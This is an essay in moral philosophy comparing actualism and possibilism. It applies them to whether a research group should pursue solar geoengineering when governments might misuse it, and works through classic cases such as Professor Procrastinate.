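# Actualism, possibilism and research that others may misuse

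## Solar geoengineering research and the question about other people's conduct

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Suppose a research group could make this technique usable. If governments then used it while also cutting greenhouse gas emissions quickly, the world would be better off than with the cuts alone. But the group expects governments to use the technique as an excuse to delay the cuts, and thinks this would leave the world worse off than if nobody had done the research. Should the group do the research?

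Two views in ethics bear on the choice. Actualists hold that whether someone ought to do an act depends on what would in fact happen if they did it, including what people would later freely and wrongly do. An actualist in the group would therefore vote against the project. Possibilists hold that someone ought to do an act if it belongs to the best course of action they could carry out, even if they would not complete it. The best course here begins with the research, which seems to favour going ahead. ("Actualism" is also the name of a thesis in metaphysics, that everything there is actually exists, and of a view in population ethics, that only actual people count morally; neither has anything to do with this one.)

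Philosophers developed both views for the single-agent case, in which the person deciding now is also the one who would act wrongly later. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who could write a good book review but would never finish it. The research group faces a two-agent case. It cannot carry out the governments' part of the best course, so a possibilist may well deny that this course is one of the group's options. The actualist's advice also seems odder than it did for the professor, since the group would be withholding something valuable because of other people's faults. The question is whether the group may treat the governments' expected conduct as fixed when deciding what to do. The answer matters a great deal, though how much depends partly on the physics of the technique.

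### How aerosol injection works

In the usual proposal, aircraft release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where it turns into tiny sulphate droplets that scatter some incoming sunlight back to space. Volcanoes occasionally have the same effect. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The philosopher Clark, in *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, cites cost estimates of $2 billion to $10 billion a year, compared with trillions a year for moving the world to renewable energy.

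The price is low partly because the technique does not address the cause of the warming. Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating in the air and dissolving in the sea, making it more acidic. Dimming the sun also does not exactly cancel the effect of greenhouse gases. Those gases trap heat day and night in every season, while reflecting sunlight cools only where and when the sun is shining, so a dose that restored the average global temperature would still leave some regions warmer, cooler, wetter or drier than they used to be. Clark reports that scientists widely agree that injection could manage some climate risks in the short term but could not replace mitigation.

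Stopping injection suddenly would be dangerous. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft have to keep replacing them, while greenhouse gases last far longer (300 to 1,000 years, according to Clark). If injection stopped while the gases were still there, temperatures would climb rapidly to the level they would have reached without it, and people and ecosystems would have to adapt in years to a change that might otherwise have taken decades. Climate researchers call this termination shock. Its size depends on how much warming the droplets were offsetting, which depends on mitigation. Abandoning a programme would be fairly safe if it lowered peak warming by a few tenths of a degree while emissions fell, but not if it offset a degree and a half while emissions were still rising. The governments' later conduct therefore affects both how dangerous the technique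 is and how much good it does.

The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue players, such as a billionaire or a small state, are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature, even though solar geoengineering would cost only a few billion dollars a year. This is a reason to concentrate on governments.

### Research, deployment and the state of the field

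The group in the example is deciding whether to study injection. Someone else would later decide whether to deploy it, that is, to release enough material for long enough to cool the climate. As Kushnir (2026) observes in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, the world has not made that decision. Much research stays far from deployment, and a modelling study of monsoon rainfall could even provide a reason never to inject anything. Clark, however, has in mind research extensive enough to enable deployment on a reasonable time scale. Such research raises the problem most sharply, because a government can hardly rely on a technique that nobody knows how to use.

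At that scale the line between the two blurs. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that after six decades of papers nobody can tell whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. The proposed remedy is Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which sets out four phases:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Study of existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
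| Small outdoor experiments on how the particles behave | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| Tests of whether sulphate spreads around the globe as models predict | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| "Monitored cooling" | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

Scientists would learn from the fourth phase, but it is also deployment in the ordinary sense of the word. Reflective estimates that the third phase would reduce uncertainty about how well injection cools by about 66%, compared with about 25% for the small experiments. A cautious government would therefore learn much of what it would want to know from the third phase, which is the research that most resembles deployment.

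Governments might find it convenient that the line between research and deployment is unclear. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties negotiating over aerosol injection. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder that paid for the exercise.) The participants failed to agree on a framework for governing it in any of the simulations, and those playing states used the unclear line to protect experiments at home. Role-play is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but it suggests that anyone who wants to use the ambiguity could.

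Funding for solar geoengineering research has grown quickly. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $267 million received by the end of 2025, $214 million of it in the last five years, and another $154 million publicly committed from 2026 onwards. Philanthropists supplied 38% of the money received, governments 33% and commercial investors 29%. Almost all of the commercial money, $75 million, went to one US-Israeli company, Stardust Solutions. Counting both past spending and commitments, the next largest single funder is the British government at $64.2 million, followed by two philanthropies, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and the Simons Foundation, at $50 million each. The US government's total is $26.5 million.

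Critics of the field report similar growth. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026) put the increase between 2020 and 2025 at more than tenfold and found that most private funders have strong ties to the technology sector. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by campaigners at Geoengineering Monitor, attributes the vast majority of the 2025 rise to public money, although on its own figures Stardust alone accounts for about two-fifths of that year's total. SRM360 found no evidence that fossil fuel interests fund the work, which is mildly reassuring, but oil companies could still cite research they did not fund.

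Solar geoengineering still received only about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion in 2025 alone. If the research holds back mitigation at present, the effect would have to come through politics, because the sums are too small to take much money away from mitigation.

Outdoor tests have gone less smoothly than fundraising. A trial in Alameda, California, of cooling marine areas with sea mist was cancelled in 2024. The American start-up Make Sunsets has released sulphur dioxide from balloons to sell "cooling credits", which is closer to a very small deployment than to an experiment. In the summer of 2026 a cloud-seeding company surprised residents of Homer, Alaska, by running tests there. Cloud seeding aims at local rain or snow and is not solar geoengineering, but legislators often deal with the two together. The local government, the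 Kenai Peninsula Borough, responded in October with a law that requires a permit for either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) praises the law as the first of its kind in the world.

Elsewhere in the United States, legislators have preferred bans. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* notes that many of the state bills of 2024 to 2026 targeted outdoor research as well as deployment. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted prohibitions. In the latest legislative session, 29 states considered 70 more bills and passed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which attributes the bills largely to misinformation about "chemtrails". Florida forbids releases of any size made "for the express purpose of affecting" temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. The Louisiana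 Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), which amends that state's ban, covers intentional release by any means, including burning aircraft fuel.

Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. It reports on a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, which more than 250 people attended in Reykjavik in October 2026. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call for governments to stop funding the work.

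### Two predictions about governments

People who distrust governments often conflate two predictions. One is that governments will cut emissions too slowly whatever the researchers do. The other is that the research will make governments behave worse than they otherwise would. Let *R* be the emission cuts that morality requires, *N* the cuts governments would make without the research, and *S* the cuts they would make with it. The first prediction is that *N* is less than *R*. The second, applied to mitigation, is that *S* is less than *N*. Neither follows from the other. Governments could cut far less than they should and ignore the research, or the prospect of injection could alarm people into cutting more.

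The first prediction is about as secure as a forecast of political behaviour can be. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies, slightly up from 2.6°C, after five years in which progress essentially stalled. All these figures are far above the Paris Agreement's goal of 1.5°C. UNEP's lowest path back to that goal would require global emissions to fall by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), current pledges would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035, even if every country carried them out.

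Climate Action Tracker also estimates that warming would be 1.9°C if governments met every target they have announced, including those for net-zero emissions. The 0.8°C difference between that figure and 2.7°C roughly measures how far governments' policies are likely to fall short of their announced targets. An actualist would plan for something near 2.7°C, while someone who plans around what governments could do would plan for 1.9°C or less.

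None of these projections supports the second prediction, because they describe one future in which some solar geoengineering research is already under way and don't compare it with a future without that research. Support has to come from evidence about how people and governments respond to the research itself. The worry is old. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist whom O'Callaghan (2026) interviewed for *'It's extremely controversial'*, explains that geoengineering was taboo for a long time because people saw it as a way to deter mitigation. Clark notes that writers on the subject often call this worry the "moral hazard" objection. The harm itself is more specifically called mitigation obstruction, a harmful reduction in mitigation caused by research into geoengineering or by the prospect of it. The second prediction also covers other kinds of misuse, such as setting the global temperature to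 suit the richest countries. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from these technologies, which makes such misuse easier to imagine but doesn't show that it will happen.

The distinction matters because one prediction supports doing the research and the other counts against it. If governments are going to cut emissions too slowly anyway, the world will be hotter and a way of cooling it will be more valuable. If the research itself slows the cuts, that is a harm it would not otherwise do. "Governments can't be trusted with the climate" fits both predictions, so it doesn't help the research group decide. Even if both predictions are true, they aren't enough to decide the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research let warming from greenhouse gases rise from 2.7°C to 3.1°C, and that injection then masked 1°C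 of it. People would feel 2.1°C of warming, with more acidic seas and the risk of termination shock. The group in the opening example believes this is worse than 2.7°C with no injection, but a real group would have to argue for that.

### What the facts require and what the evidence requires

A real group would also be unsure what governments would do. "Ought" has two senses here. In the fact-relative sense, what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, including facts that nobody knows. In the evidence-relative sense, it depends on the evidence they have. A doctor who prescribes the drug that every test supports does what she ought in the evidence-relative sense, even if the patient has an undetectable allergy and she ought, in the fact-relative sense, to have prescribed something else.

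The two can come apart in research policy too. Suppose the group thinks there is a 30% chance that governments would use its results well and a 70% chance that they would use them as an excuse. It has three options, and the values are again invented, with no research set at zero:

| Option | Governments would use results well (30%) | Governments would use them as an excuse (70%) | Expected value |
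|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | 10 | −6 | −1.2 |
| Small programme, with rules on what may follow | 6 | −1 | 1.1 |
| No research | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the evidence-relative "ought" goes by expected value, as many philosophers think it does in cases like this, the group ought to run the small programme. Yet the full programme would be better if governments would behave well, and doing nothing would be better if they would not. The group can therefore know that its choice falls short of the fact-relative best and still be right to make it. On these values, the small programme has the highest expected value whenever the chance of good behaviour is between about 14% and 56%, so the group's estimate of that chance could be far off without changing what it ought to do.

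Actualism appeals to what would in fact happen, so it is most naturally a claim about the fact-relative "ought". An actualist deciding under uncertainty will use something like the table. Actualists and possibilists can disagree even without uncertainty. If the 70% were raised to 100%, the actualist would choose to do no research, while someone who thinks the group should plan around the governments' best conduct might still care about the first column, because governments could use the results well even if they certainly won't. Two scientists who disagree about a full programme may both be actualists with different forecasts, in which case better evidence about governments could settle the matter. Such evidence could not settle a disagreement about whether the forecast should count at all.

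## Actualism and possibilism about one's own future acts

A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, he has the time, and if he accepted he could write an excellent review. But he would not write it. He would put it off week after week while the journal waited, and nothing would ever appear. If he declined, the journal would ask a less qualified reviewer, who would produce something adequate. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

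| What the professor does | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | An excellent review appears | 10 |
| Declines | Someone else's adequate review appears | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write | No review appears | 0 |

Should he accept?

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this version of the case famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) and presents it with higher stakes. In its version, the professor has to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk, and the student ends up with a first-rate job offer, a second-rate one or none.

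The professor is able to write the review. No illness or compulsion prevents him, so if he fails, he fails freely. Philosophers who discuss the case usually assume that there is a definite fact about what he would do, and they ask what he ought to do in the fact-relative sense. This makes the problem easier to state, but the problem doesn't depend on either assumption. Everyone agrees that if he accepts, he ought then to write the review, because he is then choosing between outcomes worth 10 and 0. They disagree about whether he ought to accept.

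### What each view implies

According to possibilism, an agent must perform an act at a given time if and only if they can do it then and it is part of the best series of acts they can perform from then until the last time they can act. According to actualism, they must perform it if and only if they can do it then and things would go better if they did it than if they did anything else at that time.

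Assume that nothing else in the professor's life depends on this choice. A possibilist considers all three series of acts open to him, which are accepting and writing (worth 10), declining (worth 5), and accepting but not writing (worth 0). The best series includes accepting, so the possibilist concludes that he ought to accept. An actualist compares the two things he can do today. If he accepted, he would not write, so accepting is worth 0. Declining is worth 5, so the actualist concludes that he ought to decline.

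The two views value a single act differently. A possibilist in effect values accepting at max(10, 0) = 10, the value of the best series that contains it. An actualist values it at 0, the value of the series that would actually follow. Both value declining at 5, because only one series begins that way.

It is tempting to think that actualists simply doubt whether the professor can write the review. They need not. Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, gives a step-by-step account of what it is to be able now to do something later. Someone has this ability if they can take a first step now, would then be able to take the next step, and so on until the act itself. A person at a desk can buy a Coke in five minutes' time because they can get up, could then walk to the machine, and could then put in a quarter. In this sense the professor can certainly write the review. Actualists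 and possibilists may agree about that, and about what he would do if he accepted, and still disagree about whether a series he could complete but wouldn't has any bearing on his first step. (Goldman later decided that this notion of ability was too generous for moral principles to use, a change of mind that leads towards securitism, the view that an agent ought to do the best that their present intentions and attitudes could bring about.)

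### How a puzzle about utilitarianism led to the dispute

Utilitarians hold, roughly, that someone ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda combined this rule with a principle from the logic of "ought". The conjunction principle states that if someone ought to do both A and B, then they ought to do A and they ought to do B. In symbols, with O for "ought":

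O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B)

Castañeda argued that the utilitarian rule and the conjunction principle together produce a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a teacher who, on a warm morning, would do the most good by opening the window and shutting the classroom door. The utilitarian rule implies that he ought to do both, and the conjunction principle then implies that he ought to open the window and that he ought to shut the door. But under the utilitarian rule, he ought to do an act only if it does more good than any alternative. Each act would therefore have to do more good than the other, which is impossible.

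Lars Bergström replied that the two acts aren't alternatives, since the teacher can do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal proposed attaching a time to each act and comparing it only with other acts the agent could do at that time. They also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best set of acts open to the agent, a view later called possibilism.

In 1972 Harold Zellner found a case in which attaching times did not help. The best thing Tom can do is travel to campus and teach his class. The next best is to lend his car to two people so that they can go on a date. The worst is to travel to campus and skip the class, which is what he would do if he went. Travelling and teaching would do the most good, so Tom ought to do both and, by the conjunction principle, he ought to travel. But because he would then skip the class, travelling would do less good than lending his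 car, so by the utilitarian rule it is false that he ought to travel. Tom is in the same position as the professor, and sorting out which acts are compatible does not remove the contradiction. To resolve it, we have to decide whether the fact that he would skip the class counts against setting off.

Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently published the first actualist theories in 1976. Goldman describes a faculty member, Jones, who is deciding whether to go to the office or stay at home. The best thing she could do is go to the office, attend a meeting and cast the deciding vote for a language requirement that her college ought to adopt. But nobody has told her about the vote, so if she went, she would instead talk to a student, wrongly conclude that he was faking psychological problems, and discourage him from getting the help he needs. He would then have a breakdown. At home she would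 prepare her lectures. Goldman concludes that Jones ought to stay at home, since there is little point in giving her the chance to do great things if she would do something disastrous instead.

Jones would go wrong through ignorance, but the same reasoning seems to apply when the fault lies in someone's character. Goldman imagines a lazy academic who could run the department's placement service well enough to find posts for all its graduate students, but who would neglect it and leave most of them without work. Surely this person ought not to volunteer, since a competent and hardworking colleague will otherwise take over.

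Turning this into a theory is difficult. Suppose an actualist judges each future act by comparing what would follow it with what would follow the alternatives available at that moment. If Jones were at the office, attending the meeting would turn out better than talking to the student, so she ought to attend the meeting. If she were at home, doing research would turn out better than doing the laundry, so she ought to do research. But the meeting and the research happen at the same time, so she cannot do both. Goldman avoids the conflict by working forwards one step at a time. The agent chooses whichever act available now would turn out best, and then chooses only among the acts that this one would leave open. Jones ought to stay at home, then do research, then write up her notes, and no sequence that begins with going to the office is obligatory.

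Under this procedure, the professor ought to decline the journal's invitation when it arrives, and it is false that he ought to accept and write the review. But what people ought to do can change with time. If he accepts anyway, the procedure starts again from there, and he then ought to write the review.

### Jackson and Pargetter, and the conjunction principle

The conjunction principle follows from possibilism without further assumptions. If the professor's best course is to accept and write, then accepting is part of that course, so whatever makes it true that he ought to do both also makes it true that he ought to accept. Cohen and Timmerman count this among the main attractions of possibilism in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. The principle sounds right, since it would be strange to agree that the teacher ought to open the window and shut the door but deny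 that he ought to open the window.

Jackson and Pargetter gave up the principle. In their theory, what someone ought to do is always relative to a set of options, and the relevant set depends on the question. Whether someone ought to do a particular act depends on how it compares with what they would do instead. What they ought to do over a period depends on how all the fully specified courses of action open to them in that period compare with one another. In both comparisons, the value of an option is the value of what would in fact happen if the agent took it.

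Jackson and Pargetter deny that the professor ought to accept, because accepting (0) is worse than declining (5). But when the question is what he ought to do over the next few months, they compare all three courses (10, 5 and 0) and conclude that he ought to accept and write. Together, these answers violate the conjunction principle.

This is less strange than it sounds. Supposing that the professor accepts and writes includes supposing that he behaves well next month, while supposing only that he accepts leaves next month as it would actually be. Imagine a patient who needs two drugs, the first of which is deadly without the second, and who is certain to refuse the second. One can think that the patient ought to take both and still not want them to take the first. The teacher's case sounds different because opening the window does some good whether or not he shuts the door.

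The theories differ over the professor as follows:

| Claim about the professor | Possibilism | Goldman's step-by-step actualism | Jackson and Pargetter's actualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ought to accept and write | True | False | True |
| He ought to accept | True | False | False |
| He ought to decline | False | True | True |

Goldman's theory doesn't conflict with the conjunction principle here, because it never implies that the professor ought to accept and write. Goldman still says in a footnote that the principle deserves "extreme scepticism". Jackson and Pargetter's theory has another problem. If the professor ought to decline and ought also to accept and write, he seems bound to do something wrong, since he can't do both.

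Their answer, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, is that the professor can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would not hold. Accepting would be worth 10 rather than 0, so it would not be true that he ought to decline, and he would have done everything he ought to do. He can't meet both requirements as things stand, but he can act so that only one of them applies.

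*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, a blog post, grants that this works when there is a definite fact about what the professor would do, but objects that it fails when there is only a probability. Say he has a 10% chance of writing the review if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 1, well below the 5 for declining. Even if he accepts and does write the review, he had only a 10% chance when he accepted, so the reason for declining still holds and he has done something he ought not to have done. The post concludes that his only obligation is to decline. It would be desirable for him to accept and write, but people act on reasons one act at a time, so he is not also required to carry out the whole sequence. This conclusion gives up the part of Jackson and Pargetter's theory closest to possibilism.

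Some critics complain that comparing an act with whatever the agent would do instead lumps very different alternatives together. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), from the same blog, treats the choice between sets of options as a mostly verbal issue. Everyone can agree that declining beats what the professor would do if he accepted, and that accepting and writing beats both. The remaining question is how to use the word "ought". This differs from the question of whether an act should get its value from what would follow it or from the best that could follow it, because people who disagree about that will give the professor different answers today.

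### Objections to possibilism

If the professor does what possibilists think he ought to do today, he will bring about the worst of the three outcomes. A missing book review does little harm, but other cases are more serious. Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, imagines that Smith has to decide now whether to agree to help at an important charity event next weekend. If Smith accepts, he won't help, and the charity will close, which will do enormous harm to the people who depend on it. In the professor's table, this would be like replacing the 0 with −1,000. For an actualist, the case for declining becomes overwhelming. The possibilist's verdict stays the same however low the number goes, because it depends only on the best course. Woodard finds it very hard to believe that what Smith would do has no bearing at all on whether he ought to accept.

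A possibilist can reply that nobody who did everything possibilism requires would ever cause the disaster. On this view, Smith ought to accept and help, and if he accepts and then stays at home, possibilists can identify what he did wrong. Woodard concedes that this is a good reply. Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman add that Smith may also have a conditional obligation: given that he won't help, he ought to decline. This makes possibilism more plausible, but today Smith can only accept or decline the invitation, and if he accepts because he ought to, the charity will collapse.

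Another objection concerns advice. If the professor asked a friend who knew him well whether to accept, the friend would tell him to decline, which naturally suggests that he ought to decline. Goldman imagines advising a politically radical friend to turn down a university job because the social climate there would turn them into a conservative elitist. Goldman argues that if you were deciding whether to take the same job, it would be irresponsible to ignore the same information about yourself.

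Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson have replied that the right advice can be false. The friend, like everyone else, ought to do the best they can. Since they can't get the professor to write the review, the best they can do is get him to decline. They should therefore tell him that he ought to decline, even though he ought not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feldman compares this to advising an ornery child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, adults shouldn't say "turn right", but nobody would conclude from this that the child ought to turn left.

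Feldman is right that the best thing to say can be false. But the professor's friend doesn't seem to be tricking the professor. What the adults tell the child works only if they hide their reasoning, whereas the friend can explain everything to the professor ("you'll never write it, so let someone else do it") and the advice is just as good. A possibilist would probably do better to say that the friend's advice is a true statement of a conditional obligation.

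Feldman takes the professor's failure to write as given when he works out what the friend should say. This is consistent with possibilism, because possibilists, as Woodard defines them, set aside only how the agent would act later. When someone else will make the later choice, possibilists count what that person would do, just as actualists do. So a possibilist need not tell the research group to plan as if governments will do the best they can.

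The objection from prudence uses a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith is deciding whether to buy a plane ticket. It would be best for him to buy it and board the plane, and he could do both. But he is afraid of flying, and if he bought the ticket he would stay at home and waste the money. Woodard thinks it is even harder to believe here that what Smith would do is irrelevant. If it is relevant to what Smith ought to do for his own good, possibilists need to explain why similar facts should be irrelevant to what he ought to do morally.

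Goldman had made the same point with contraception. A doctor recommends a diaphragm as medically preferable to the Pill, but the patient knows that she won't always bother to use it and that it is important for her not to get pregnant. Choosing the Pill seems perfectly rational. Goldman then changes the patient's reason for avoiding pregnancy from convenience to the severe genetic condition her child would suffer from, and sees no reason for the answer to change.

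Zimmerman replies that possibilists treat morality and prudence alike, because what matters in both is what the agent can control. Smith has just as much control over whether he boards when only his own holiday is at stake as when a friend is waiting for him at his destination, so in both cases he ought to buy the ticket and board. This removes the inconsistency, but it means accepting that Smith ought to buy a ticket he is going to waste. Not everyone will find that absurd, since theorists of rational choice have long disagreed about whether rational people should settle for a worse plan because of what will tempt them later. Still, the case counts against possibilism. Telling the professor to accept may appeal to us partly because we suspect he is using his laziness as an excuse to avoid work he owes to others. Nobody suspects that of Smith, and without that suspicion there is much less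 reason to accept the possibilist's advice.

Woodard also suggests where possibilists go wrong. Most reasons for acting concern what an act would cause, or whether it is good or right in itself. Possibilists need a more unusual kind of reason, namely that the act is part of the best pattern of action the agent could perform, whether or not the agent will perform the rest. Perhaps such reasons exist. But possibilists also have to say that, for the agent's own later acts, only the pattern matters, and not what the act would lead the agent to do. Woodard calls this "gratuitously extreme". Someone can think the professor has a reason to accept, because accepting is the first half of the best pattern, and also think he has a reason to decline.

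### Objections to actualism

Actualists have to think about the review in two ways. When the professor asks whether to accept, he treats his later failure to write as a fixed fact, like tomorrow's weather, but when he asks whether to write, he treats it as a choice he could make either way. This can look incoherent. Goldman replies with the case of two drivers, Green and White, heading for a collision. When we ask what Green ought to do, we take it as given that White will swerve right, but when we ask what White ought to do, swerving right is one of several options. Nobody thinks this is confused, and Goldman argues that it is no more confused to think about one person at two times in the same way.

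Goldman adds that we have no more direct control over our own future acts than over other people's. The professor can decide today to write the review next month, but he may change his mind. A teacher who expects students to read confidential records won't leave them lying around the office. If the same teacher can't resist reading letters of recommendation about themselves, they should likewise keep away from the letters.

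These comparisons support actualism about one's own future only if it is already acceptable to treat other people's conduct as fixed. This assumption is reasonable for Green and White, but Goldman's argument can't help a research group decide whether it may treat governments' conduct as fixed, because the argument assumes that it may. Goldman also says that noticing you are likely to fail can sometimes shame you into succeeding, but your noticing that someone else is likely to fail doesn't usually have that effect on them, so the two kinds of case differ.

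The most common complaint about actualism is that it lets people avoid a duty just by having a rotten character, even when they could easily fulfil it. Cohen and Timmerman call this the "Not Demanding Enough" objection. Actualism implies that a conscientious reviewer in the professor's position would have to accept, but that the professor doesn't have to, just because he is lazy. The problem seems worse when the failure is deliberate. Suppose a teacher has promised to return her students' papers tomorrow but has already decided not to mark them. If she took the papers home tonight, she would leave them unmarked, but if she took home some books instead, she would get useful research done. An actualist seems to have to say that she ought to take the books, as though she could get out of her promise by deciding to break it.

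One of Goldman's replies is that moral theories should assess decisions as well as acts, because decisions are under our control and have effects. If the teacher would mark the papers once she had decided to, she ought to make that decision, take them home and mark them. She ought to take the books only if no decision she could still make would change what happens. Another reply is that actualism doesn't imply that people may simply put up with their faults. Goldman describes a student from a conservative small town who has come to doubt the values she grew up with. She can't change them just by deciding to, but going to a large liberal university would change them, and if that would make her act better later in life, she ought to go.

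Goldman also distinguishes what someone ought to do from the obligations they have. A security guard still has a duty to check the back entrance at eleven, even if he ought to be at the front catching a burglar. The teacher still has an obligation to return the papers, even if, all things considered, she ought to take home the books. The fact that she would have watched television instead of marking still reveals a weakness of character, whatever she does tonight. Jackson and Pargetter can go further, because on their theory the professor who declines ought to have accepted and written, and has failed to do so.

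Possibilists won't be satisfied, because none of this implies that the professor ought to accept. But the replies address much of what made the complaint persuasive. An actualist can criticise the professor's character, tell him to improve it and insist that he resolve to write the review if that would work. The actualist won't, however, tell him to accept when no resolution he could make would get the review written.

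Possibilists, like actualists, can be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson about Apathetic Andy, who has two equally good courses of action open to him. He could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, or he could spend tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity, and give the money tomorrow. Andy finds Singer tedious, but he will give the money only if he reads him. Actualists say that he ought to read Singer. Possibilists have to say that he may play video games, since doing so is part of one of the best courses he could take, and this excuses him from doing something about his character.

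Actualism has its most disturbing implications when the way to prevent a worse act is itself terrible. Suppose a murderer could easily kill nobody, but will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today. If each death counts as −1, killing today leads to −1 and not killing today leads to −10. An actualist who accepts these values has to conclude that the murderer ought to kill today. A possibilist points out that the best course, worth 0, begins with killing nobody today. Cohen and Timmerman call this the "Bad Behavior" objection to actualism and add that, if the actualist is right, the murderer is presumably immune from moral criticism for the killing.

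Goldman discusses a similar case. Smith is robbing an old woman's pawnshop when a family of six walks in. Unless he murders her at once, she will call for help, the family will respond, and he will murder all six. Goldman's first reply is that actualism doesn't settle how bad each act is. If a murder now is infinitely bad and any future murder only finitely bad, an actualist can say that Smith ought not to kill the woman. Goldman admits that this may seem artificial, and in any case thinks that killing her is the best resolution of a terrible situation. People may have the opposite intuition because they are thinking about a real robber, who would be weighing a certain murder against murders he only might commit. Such a robber could well be wrong to kill her in the evidence-relative sense.

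Goldman also asks what possibilists would say if Smith could protect the family by knocking the woman unconscious. Few people would object to requiring that. But if saving six people from Smith is a reason to knock her out, why is it no reason at all to kill her? This is a good point against anyone who thinks that predicted wrongdoing never matters, but it doesn't show that predicted wrongdoing matters enough to justify murder. One can think that Smith has a strong reason to stop himself from killing the family and also that the woman has a right not to die because he can't be trusted.

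Jackson and Pargetter can say a little more than Goldman, because on their theory the murderer who kills one person today still violates a requirement to kill nobody over the two days, so he isn't blameless. But they still have to say that, of the things he can do today, he ought to kill one person.

The professor's case is easier for actualists because he wrongs nobody by declining. A research group that decided against developing solar geoengineering would be more like him than like the murderer, because its decision might be a mistake but would not be an attack on anyone.

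## Views between actualism and possibilism

Actualists excuse Professor Procrastinate from accepting the review because he would not write it. There are two possible reasons why he wouldn't. He might be weak-willed. Even if he accepted today and sincerely intended to write the review, he would put it off until it was too late. He will be able to write it when the time comes, but nothing he could decide today would get him to do so. Or he might be deceitful. If he accepted today, he would already have decided to break his promise. But he could decide today to accept and write the review, and if he did, he would write an excellent one.

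Goldman's step-by-step actualism implies that both professors ought to decline, because nothing would get written if either accepted. This is sensible advice for the weak-willed professor but hard to believe for the deceitful one, who can bring about the best outcome just by making a different decision today. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore describes a similar character, Professor Malice, who dislikes a book's author and would accept an invitation to review the book in order to write an unfair review. A fair review from him is worth 100, declining is worth 75, and an unfair review is worth −100. Malice always does what he intends to do, so only his present spite prevents him from writing the fair review.

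### Control over one's later acts

Portmore argues that actualists treat too much as fixed. When we ask whether someone ought to do one thing, we should not assume that they will do another if they now have just as much control over both. Suppose Katia is going to kill a police officer for his gun, and the officer's brother will then come after her. It would be absurd for her to reason that she ought to kill the officer because she will need a gun to defend herself from the brother. He will come after her only if she kills the officer, and she can still decide not to.

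Portmore accepts that people should take some predictions about themselves into account. If someone will freely choose to drink too much tonight, and no intention they could form this afternoon would stop them, then this afternoon they can only plan around it, so they ought to arrange a ride home.

Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, argue that actualists draw an arbitrary line unless they add a condition about control. Their example is Suzy, a sadistic doctor. Two injections of one drug would cure her patient completely, and two injections of another would let him live half as long. Any other combination, or no injection at all, would kill him. Suzy is going to give him nothing. If she began the complete cure, she would not finish it, but if she began the partial cure, she would. Actualists conclude that she ought to begin the partial cure. They excuse her from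 the complete cure because she wouldn't give its second injection, yet they still require the first injection of the partial cure, even though she isn't going to give that either. If she has the same control now over both injections, it is difficult to see why one prediction should excuse her when the other doesn't.

Acts done at the same moment make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case from Goldman's 1978 paper *Doing the Best One Can*, in which Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. It would be best for her to stay in her lane at the same speed. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, though less if she also accelerated. Jones is in fact going to change lanes without accelerating. It seems she ought to accelerate, since she is going to change lanes, and also that she ought to stay in her lane, since she isn't going to accelerate.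 But if she did both, she would hit the back of the truck. Goldman concludes that we should compare complete combinations of what Jones can do at that moment, without holding any part of them fixed.

### Securitism

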